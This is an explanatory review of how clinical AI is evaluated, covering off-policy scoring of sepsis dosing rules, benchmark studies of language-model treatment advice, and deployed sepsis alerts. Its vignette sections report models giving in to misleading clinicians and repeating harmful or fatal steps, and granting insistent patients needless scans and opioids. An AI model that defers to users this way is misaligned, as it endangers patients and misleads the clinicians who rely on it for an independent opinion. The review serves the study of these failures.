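A developer can turn forecasts into recommendations by building a separate model for each drug and choosing the drug with the lowest predicted risk. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) did this for antidepressants, using insurance claims from 745,356 patients in Taiwan. In the fifth of patients held out for testing, the AUC for predicting treatment failure was 0.63 for a first antidepressant and 0.75 for later treatments.

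To estimate whether the recommendations would help, the researchers imitated a trial. They compared test patients whose doctors had happened to prescribe the model's choice with patients under usual care. For first treatments, the failure rate was 16% lower among patients who received the model's choice. It was only 8% lower when they were compared with patients whose drug matched one drawn at random in the same proportions as the model's recommendations. So about half of the apparent benefit came from matching drugs to individuals, and the rest came from favouring certain drugs for everyone.

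The definition of failure weakens the result further. Most failures were changes of prescription; hospital stays and emergency visits were much rarer. The study did not count stopping the drug as failure, since many people stop because they feel better, so it also missed patients who quit because of side effects and never came back. Wu and colleagues tested the models only on Taiwan's insurance data, and they describe their findings as associations that need to be tested in a trial.

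### How to score a dosing rule that nobody followed

An antidepressant is one decision, but a patient in intensive care may need a new dose every few hours, and few patients will have received exactly what a new rule would have recommended throughout. Off-policy evaluation tries to get an answer from those few. A common method is weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the rule's recommendations. Researchers first estimate how often doctors gave each dose to patients in a given state. Each past patient then gets a weight:

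weight = product, over all decisions, of (probability that the rule gives the recorded dose ÷ probability that doctors gave it)

The estimated value of the rule is the weighted average of the outcomes:

value = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the rule always gives a drug that doctors give to half of similar patients. A patient who received the drug gets a factor of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, because she also represents a similar patient who didn't receive it. A patient who didn't receive it gets a factor of 0 and is excluded from the estimate. After three such decisions, a patient whose treatment matched the rule every time has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

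The older, unweighted version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is right on average, but a few huge weights can produce absurd estimates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried it on sepsis records where the true value had to lie between −100 and 100, and got estimates many orders of magnitude outside that range. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains.

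Both versions need positivity and exchangeability to hold at every decision, so neither can evaluate a dose that doctors never gave.

Even when doctors did sometimes choose the recommended dose, very few patients may determine the result. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Suppose that seven of ten patients have a weight of 0, two have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 8. The weights add up to 10, and their squares add up to 1 + 1 + 64 = 66. The effective sample size is therefore 10²/66, or about 1.5 patients. If all ten had the same weight, it would be 10. The patient with a weight of 8 accounts for 80% of the estimate, so the estimated survival under the rule is 80% if he lived and the other two died, and 20% if he died and they lived.

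Long stays quickly make this worse. If doctors agree with the rule half the time, the chance that they agree on 13 decisions in a row is 1 in 8,192. The average stay in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used was 13 four-hour periods. Of their 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. (This way of counting gives a higher number than the formula, and would give 3 in the ten-patient example.) Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 periods, so they were not typical. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

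Importance sampling can be unreliable even with only two decisions per patient. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated rules for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, with one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. With importance sampling, the effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94 people. Rhee therefore rejected it and instead used a method that models future outcomes, which has its own assumptions.

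### The AI Clinician and its critics

Three of Gottesman's collaborators were also building the best-known system of this kind. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and sorted each period into one of 750 states. For each state, the program chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors such as norepinephrine. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

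The team developed the system on 17,083 admissions to one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 from 128 other US hospitals. They built 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. In the test data, this version's median value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

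Lower mortality among patients whose doses were close to a rule's suggestions is weak evidence that the rule works. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for a sepsis rule they had trained, but also for a rule that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. The patients given the largest doses die most often because they tend to be the sickest (confounding by indication), and their doses are also the furthest from those of any rule that mostly suggests small ones.

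Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, focused on an odd result in the original AI Clinician paper. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They blamed the evaluation method. When a rule departs from what doctors did in a difficult case, the case gets almost no weight, so the rule is hardly penalised if the patient died, while the doctors' score includes all of those deaths.

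They also objected to the four-hour periods. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a doctor can restore it with a vasopressor. The summary of that period may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the program could learn to recommend the drug for patients who don't need it. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour periods, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

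Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient proves little. They were right that a different model could not show what the original system would have recommended. Their explanation of the no-drug result was less reassuring. They wrote that the method scores a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This makes the same bias less likely, but comparing how sick the heavily weighted patients were would have tested for it more directly.

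The reply also pointed out that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This was meant to show that the system did not suggest treatments that doctors almost never used. But 5% is a low rate for importance sampling, because a single match at that rate multiplies a patient's weight by about 20, and two matches multiply it by about 400. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

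### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later trained a model for a narrower decision, which was whether a patient already on norepinephrine should also start vasopressin in a given hour. The model's choices match doctors' far more often on a single yes-or-no question than they would on 25 combinations of doses. The researchers trained and tuned the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors did, and usually earlier in the illness.

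| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ-failure score (0–24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

A recommendation at 0.15, as in the earlier example of the 71-year-old man, would therefore be fairly typical of this model.

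Weighted importance sampling gave the model an advantage of 31 points of reward (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among 628 California patients held back from training, the advantage was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129. In a separate analysis of the outside hospitals, the odds of dying were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the model's. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally.

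Unrecorded differences between patients could also explain the result. The researchers calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both following the rule and dying to account for all of it. The E-value was 1.46, so a factor that raised both by about half would be enough. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and both could matter that much. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that the apparent benefit is larger than randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs suggest. In those trials, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). They do not refute the model, though, because good timing could make the drug more effective.

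A high E-value would not have shown that the advantage was real either. In Rhee's stroke study, one rule appeared to beat the doctors with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value above 18. The reward was based on patients' disability after three months, which largely reflects how severe the stroke was. Rhee then used the admission data to predict each patient's outcome and rewarded the rule only when patients did better than predicted. With this correction, the advantage shrank by three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, by Rhee's estimate, but that is not enough to explain the whole drop. The same check would be useful for the vasopressin model, because its reward includes death in hospital, which also depends heavily on how sick patients were at the start.

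A good average score can also hide poor advice for some patients. The sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) outscored doctors overall but did significantly worse in complex cases.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their rule only on stored data, and they say it needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. A 2025 review, *Transforming sepsis management*, wrongly calls the work a prospective validation in real intensive care units. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, says that systems like the AI Clinician still need prospective evaluation before deployment.

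One trial is testing whether starting vasopressin early helps patients on average. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, published in 2025, hospitals are randomly assigned to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and they later switch to the other threshold. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold for individual patients. To find out whether the model picks a better moment for each patient than a fixed threshold does, researchers would need a separate trial in which only some doctors see the model's recommendations.

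## Tests on written cases: how language models err in treatment advice

Researchers often test language models on written patient cases, called vignettes, and ask experts what a good answer would contain. They do this because a language model can write almost any plan, and few if any past patients will have had exactly that care. Past records are more useful for testing a dosing rule, which chooses from a short list of actions, because researchers can search for patients who received what it recommends. Researchers can also use the experts' list to count what a language model failed to mention, which is hard to do from records alone.

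### Care the model leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, took 100 cases that primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists about, ten from each of ten specialties, and rewrote them so that nobody could recognise the patients. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and the researchers merged the proposals into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

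A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means a good plan includes the option, and leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means a good plan avoids the option, and doing it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm. Options rated 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The researchers revised the study in 2026. They tested 45 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but focused on 20 recent ones and on four medical products that look up articles and guidelines before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The maximum was 22.2% in an earlier version of the study, which was covered in PPC Land's *stanford study finds ai medical models make severe clinical errors*. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions by the model. The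 four medical products made the fewest errors.

For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical plan of doing nothing for any patient, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such a plan can only err by omission, so in the other 63% there was no action that all three physicians considered severely harmful to omit. The share of cases with severe errors was about a third lower with the weakest model than with the do-nothing plan, and more than nine-tenths lower with the best system.

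The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a septic patient needs six things: blood cultures (weight 24), a repeat blood test (8) and four pieces of advice (1 each), for a total weight of 36. A plan that omits only the blood cultures includes five of the six items, but its recall, the share of the total weight it includes, is 12/36, or 33%. Its precision, the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, is 100%. The score combines the two as 2 × 100 × 33 / (100 + 33), or about 50%. AMBOSS, which makes one of the medical products, reports the highest score of any system, 86.15%.

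Some of these omissions matter less than others, since many were counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The grader was another language model, and although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, it often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. The count could also miss some omissions, because the list of options came from language models and may lack actions that none of the eight proposed.

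The study also included a randomised experiment with 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than the leading models alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than before and higher than GPT-5.4's advice.

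A clinician with automation bias would also add every suggestion, and this worked here because GPT-5.4 was usually right. The experiment does not show whether these physicians would have noticed a dangerous suggestion.

### Care the patient does not need

A plan that orders every plausible test leaves little out. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm, so a wasteful but harmless test did little to lower a model's NOHARM score.

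In a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman tested whether language models hold back from recommending unnecessary care. They used 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against tests and treatments of little value. UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* reports that they wrote ten cases for each recommendation in which the patient should not have the test or treatment, and five in which the patient should. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture needs no scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and has new back pain at night may well need one. Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered each of the 225 cases three times. Another AI system graded the 4,050 answers and physicians checked them, according to *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских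 рекомендациях*, a Russian news report.

The models recommended care in 5.4% of the answers where it was unneeded, and wrongly withheld it in 0.6% of the others. Most of the unneeded care came from two topics. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* gives rates of 42.8% for ultrasound of small thyroid nodules found by chance and 28.3% for electrocardiograms (ECGs) in low-risk patients. Each topic had 180 answers (10 cases × 6 models × 3 runs), so these rates correspond to 77 and 51 errors. The overall rate corresponds to about 146 errors in 2,700 answers, which leaves about 18 errors in 2,340 answers, or 0.8%, for the other 13 topics.

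Experts disagree about both of these topics. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give different advice on nodules smaller than a centimetre, and most of the ECG errors involved patients with palpitations, which can be a good reason for an ECG. The models also differed on the disputed questions, with one recommending the unneeded test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A clinic that switched from one model to the other could change the care of most such patients without anyone deciding to.

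The models' recommendations were much less restrained when they had to write a whole plan. For a study in *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real clinic and emergency visits, then compared the resulting plans with those the treating physicians had recorded. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the physicians' plans $97, at 2026 Medicare rates. Plans from systems built for medicine were no more restrained than those from general-purpose ones. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* gives a range of $209 to $599 across the 20 general-purpose models.

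Extra tests and extra referrals each made up about half of the difference in cost. Physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, but the AI systems ordered some in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a routine blood panel. The AI systems also suggested nearly twice as many new drugs as the physicians, though Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* notes that the cost totals exclude drug prices. Even with the most frugal instructions, the AI plans cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians'.

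Some of the extra care was warranted. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included orders that the physician had left out, so the physicians' plans are an imperfect standard. However, the physicians had the advantage of examining the patients.

The two studies used different tasks, which probably explains much of the contrast. Ariel's team wrote cases in which the right answer was meant to be clear, while models in the cost study had to write an open-ended plan. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared the two tasks within the same models, using 19 mental-health cases. Each of 29 models recommended treatments and, separately, rated a list of options for the same patient. Depending on the model, 3% to 14% of the recommendations were options that the same model had rated as poor. Claude Opus 5, which recommended a wide range of options and rated them strictly, had the highest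 rate.

A clinic could therefore ask a model to rate each item in its own plan and drop those with low ratings, but this would work badly if the model rates leniently. Other models rated 15% of Qwen3-8B's recommendations as poor, while Qwen3-8B rated only 4% as poor. In the NOHARM study, a model improved a plan by an average of 2.6 percentage points more when it reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own. Reviewing did not always help, and the gain depended on a strong model doing the final review.

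### Agreement with a mistaken clinician

Doctors often tell a language model what they think before asking for its advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes the answer. The study tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in all, on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version was given the case alone, then the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, either expert or misleading, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert list included the correct diagnosis, while the misleading list left it out and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them harmful.

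After seeing the expert list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain is copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. After seeing the misleading list, they included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The models also repeated harmful steps. The researchers ran each case 20 times and counted the steps that appeared in at least one answer. GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 77.8% of those that could cause death. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 37.7% and 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 31.1% and 11.1%. Seeing the list raised Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps by only about half a percentage point, so it would probably have suggested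 many of them without it.

A second opinion is valuable because it may catch what the first one missed. If the doctor's view has influenced the model, its agreement may only repeat that view, and the doctor cannot tell this from the text, which reads like independent analysis. In another experiment, the researchers let the model choose a diagnosis and then argued against it. They argued for the correct diagnosis when the model had been wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when it had been right. The last column below adds a simple calculation that assumes the doctor is right in half of these disagreements.

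| Model | Gives in when the doctor is right | Gives in when the doctor is wrong | Chance that the doctor is right, if the model gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5, no added reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |

When GPT-4o changes its answer to agree with a doctor, her chance of being right rises only from 50% to 51%, so she learns almost nothing. GPT-5 with high reasoning is more informative when it changes its answer, but it also rejects about three-quarters of correct arguments. A doctor who defers to it in those cases would abandon a correct diagnosis. Newer versions have since replaced these models, and a hospital would need to repeat the test on the one it uses.

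Lopez and colleagues suggest that when a model tends to agree with its user, doctors should ask for its opinion before giving their own. A doctor who sees the model's answer early might lean on it, but she can avoid this by first writing down her own view without showing it to the model. Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement that the clinician was not confident. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert list. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

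Another remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and kept 73.1% of the helpful ones. It worked less well for GPT-4o, which repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its answers.

### Choosing a drug

One NOHARM case concerns a 68-year-old woman whose melanoma had spread. After a dose of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, she had a severe reaction: her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Its plan limited any further attempt to places with intensive care. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which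 the researchers present as the weaker example, advised going ahead with a slower infusion, protective drugs and checks every 15 minutes. A busy reviewer could easily miss this error because the plan includes so many precautions.

Other drug errors are less dangerous. La Voce di Venezia's *LLM favoriscono farmaci di marca più visibili online* describes a *Nature Health* study led by Daiju Ueda, which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and MedGemma. Each prompt specified the disease and the active ingredient and asked for up to three US-approved products. On average, 5.5 products qualified, but a single one accounted for 97.5% of first choices. The models favoured brand names and products prominent on Google and Wikipedia, and they sometimes recommended products no longer on sale.

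The researchers estimate that annual costs for the ingredients with complete price data would rise by $55.6 million, or 1,019%, if US purchases followed these recommendations. Asking for generic or cheap drugs moved the answers towards less expensive products. A pharmacist would quickly notice a discontinued product and can often replace a brand with a generic.

The researchers supplied the active ingredient, so their test could not show whether a model would choose an unsafe one. It did not cover doses, drug interactions or adjustments for poor kidney function. NOHARM is also a weak test of dosing, because a plan gets half credit for naming the right drug with a different dose or duration.

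### What a written case leaves out

Whoever writes a test case has already decided which facts matter. For 61% of the NOHARM cases, reviewers adjusted the recommendations or added missing details, and the researchers say these clarifications may have improved the scores of both models and physicians. In practice, a doctor may paste in a record that has the wrong weight or lacks a recent kidney test. The models in NOHARM had to answer in a single turn, so the benchmark cannot show whether they would notice such problems and ask about them.

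Scoring a single answer also leaves out follow-up care. Omitting a test does less damage if the doctor sees the patient again in two days and orders it then than if the next visit is in six months. An extra test can lead to further tests and treatment, which the $314 does not include. Wu and colleagues warn that their harm rates come from selected cases and are not rates of injury in practice. Most of their cases were also low-urgency outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to a patient in septic shock.

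Patients' wishes are mostly absent too. ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* reports that Ariel's team worded its questions neutrally, from a doctor's point of view. The team did not test what happens when a worried patient insists. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested this with simulated emergency patients who pressed for scans and opioids. On average, the models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% for opioids. The researchers suggest that models give less weight to the harms of a needless scan, such as radiation and incidental findings, because those harms are delayed and uncertain.

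Refusing is not always right either. The woman with melanoma had a reason to accept a risk that a healthier patient would not take. Her doctors would need to find out how well she understood the risk and what she hoped to gain from another dose.

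## Observation of deployed systems and of the people who review them

Hospitals that already use a model can measure how often it interrupts a nurse during a shift and whether she still reads its alerts after six months. Studies that use written cases cannot measure either. Hospitals can also compare patients' outcomes before and after the launch, though this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

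### The first Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

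They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan's staff got an alert at a score of 6 or more, which is within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
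| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases (843 of 2,552). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

A correct alert is useful only if staff have not already acted. Of the 843 septic patients the model caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 stays it flagged. These 183 were 7% of all septic patients. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* wrongly gives the figure as 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed, which understates the share of missed patients the model caught.

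Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model trained on this definition predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. Singh thought the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

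The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises and she gets an alert for a condition she already suspects. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model depended on such clues. They calculated its accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time excluding more of the later scores.

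| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Some of the drop may come from having less data so early in a stay. The first order was most often a lactate test, which a doctor may order without suspecting sepsis. But only these early scores could give a doctor new information, and they were the least accurate.

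Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published good results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one such case, a hospital's randomised project with 598 septic emergency patients. Combining the model's alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The project tested the alert and the message together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The result does suggest that a weak model can speed up care if its alert reaches someone who can act on it.

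### The revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first version, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site and threshold.

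The model still produced many false alarms. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold that caught 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would catch far fewer septic patients if it used Emory's threshold. Such differences are a form of dataset shift, and the researchers advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

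The 60% also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour before their blood count came back, because the model is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught 42% of all cases there (0.70 × 60%). Staff had probably already recognised many of the excluded patients, because a patient meets the sepsis definition only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics.

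The same requirement causes a more serious problem when nobody recognises that a patient has sepsis. He gets no antibiotics, so the study counts him as not septic. It would also count an alert for him as a false alarm, although the hospital bought the model to catch patients like him.

The choice of patients can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to staff. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. But in 68% of the visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were easy to tell apart from septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from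 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance to 0.94 under the one used for US hospital quality reports.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a third way that reported performance can be inflated. They first evaluated the model using one score for each of 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. For septic patients they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. This method ignores false alarms that septic patients set off earlier in their stay. They then evaluated every hour of every stay separately, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not tuned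 the model on its own patients. With a tuned version, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and Currey's team recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the hourly AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later become septic often trigger an early false alert, and muting then hides the later, well-timed one. This matters less if staff respond to the first alert by examining the patient and watching him closely, because they may not need the second.

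Epic told Wong and Currey's team that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version, four years after the Michigan study.

### Watson for Oncology

The Epic model's errors can show up later in the patient's record. A cancer treatment recommendation is harder to check, as the history of IBM's Watson for Oncology illustrates. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson. A user entered a patient's details, and the software sorted the possible treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid.

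In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents about the product. A few doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had made up most of the patients in the training cases and supplied the treatments they preferred. The software therefore learned one hospital's opinions, without data on patient survival that could correct them. The documents also described unsafe recommendations. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, the software suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a test case and not a real patient.

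Most published evaluations measured how often the software agreed with doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared it with a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancers and found 93% agreement. They counted a case as agreement if the software had either recommended the panel's choice or listed it for consideration. The panel had also taken a second look at the cases where it first differed from the software. Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied 362 patients in China and found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but 12% for stomach cancer, partly because Chinese doctors used drugs that were not part of American practice.

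The rate at which the software and doctors agree is a poor measure of the software's quality. It does not show who was right when they differed, and software that always agreed would never change a patient's treatment. A more useful study would have tested whether patients did better with the software, but IBM never published a randomised trial showing that they did. In 2022 it sold the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

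### When outcomes improve after a launch

Some hospitals have seen patients do better after they introduced a model. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a sepsis model that two emergency departments in San Diego began using in December 2022. COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm when the patient is unlike those in its training data. Its alerts go to nurses, who each see an average of 1.65 a month. Nurses responded to over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and staff closed only 5.9% without an answer.

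Before the launch 10.3% of septic patients died in hospital, and in the five months afterwards 9.5% did. The researchers did not simply compare these rates. They built a statistical model of earlier trends, which predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. They therefore credit it with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. The calculation divides the observed change into two parts:

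observed change = (actual rate − predicted rate without the model) + (predicted rate without the model − earlier rate)

−0.8 = (9.5 − 11.4) + (11.4 − 10.3) = −1.9 + 1.1

The 11.4% benefit is an estimate rather than an observed change, and more than half of it depends on the prediction that deaths were about to rise. A direct comparison of the 5,065 patients before and the 1,152 after gives a change between a drop of 2.7 points and a rise of 1.1, which on its own is compatible with no effect.

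A change in who counts as septic could also lower the death rate. The two departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 a day after it. If the alerts led staff to test and treat people with milder infections, adding those people to the sepsis group would have lowered its death rate without saving anyone. The patients' organ-failure scores at the onset of sepsis were the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation. The later period also fell between December and April, when infections are common.

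The benefit was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Both used COMPOSER, so the researchers had no hospital without it for comparison over the same months. They knew of no other improvement project at the time, but preparations for the launch had begun about six months earlier and may have made staff think of sepsis more often, which would be hard to separate from the effect of the alerts.

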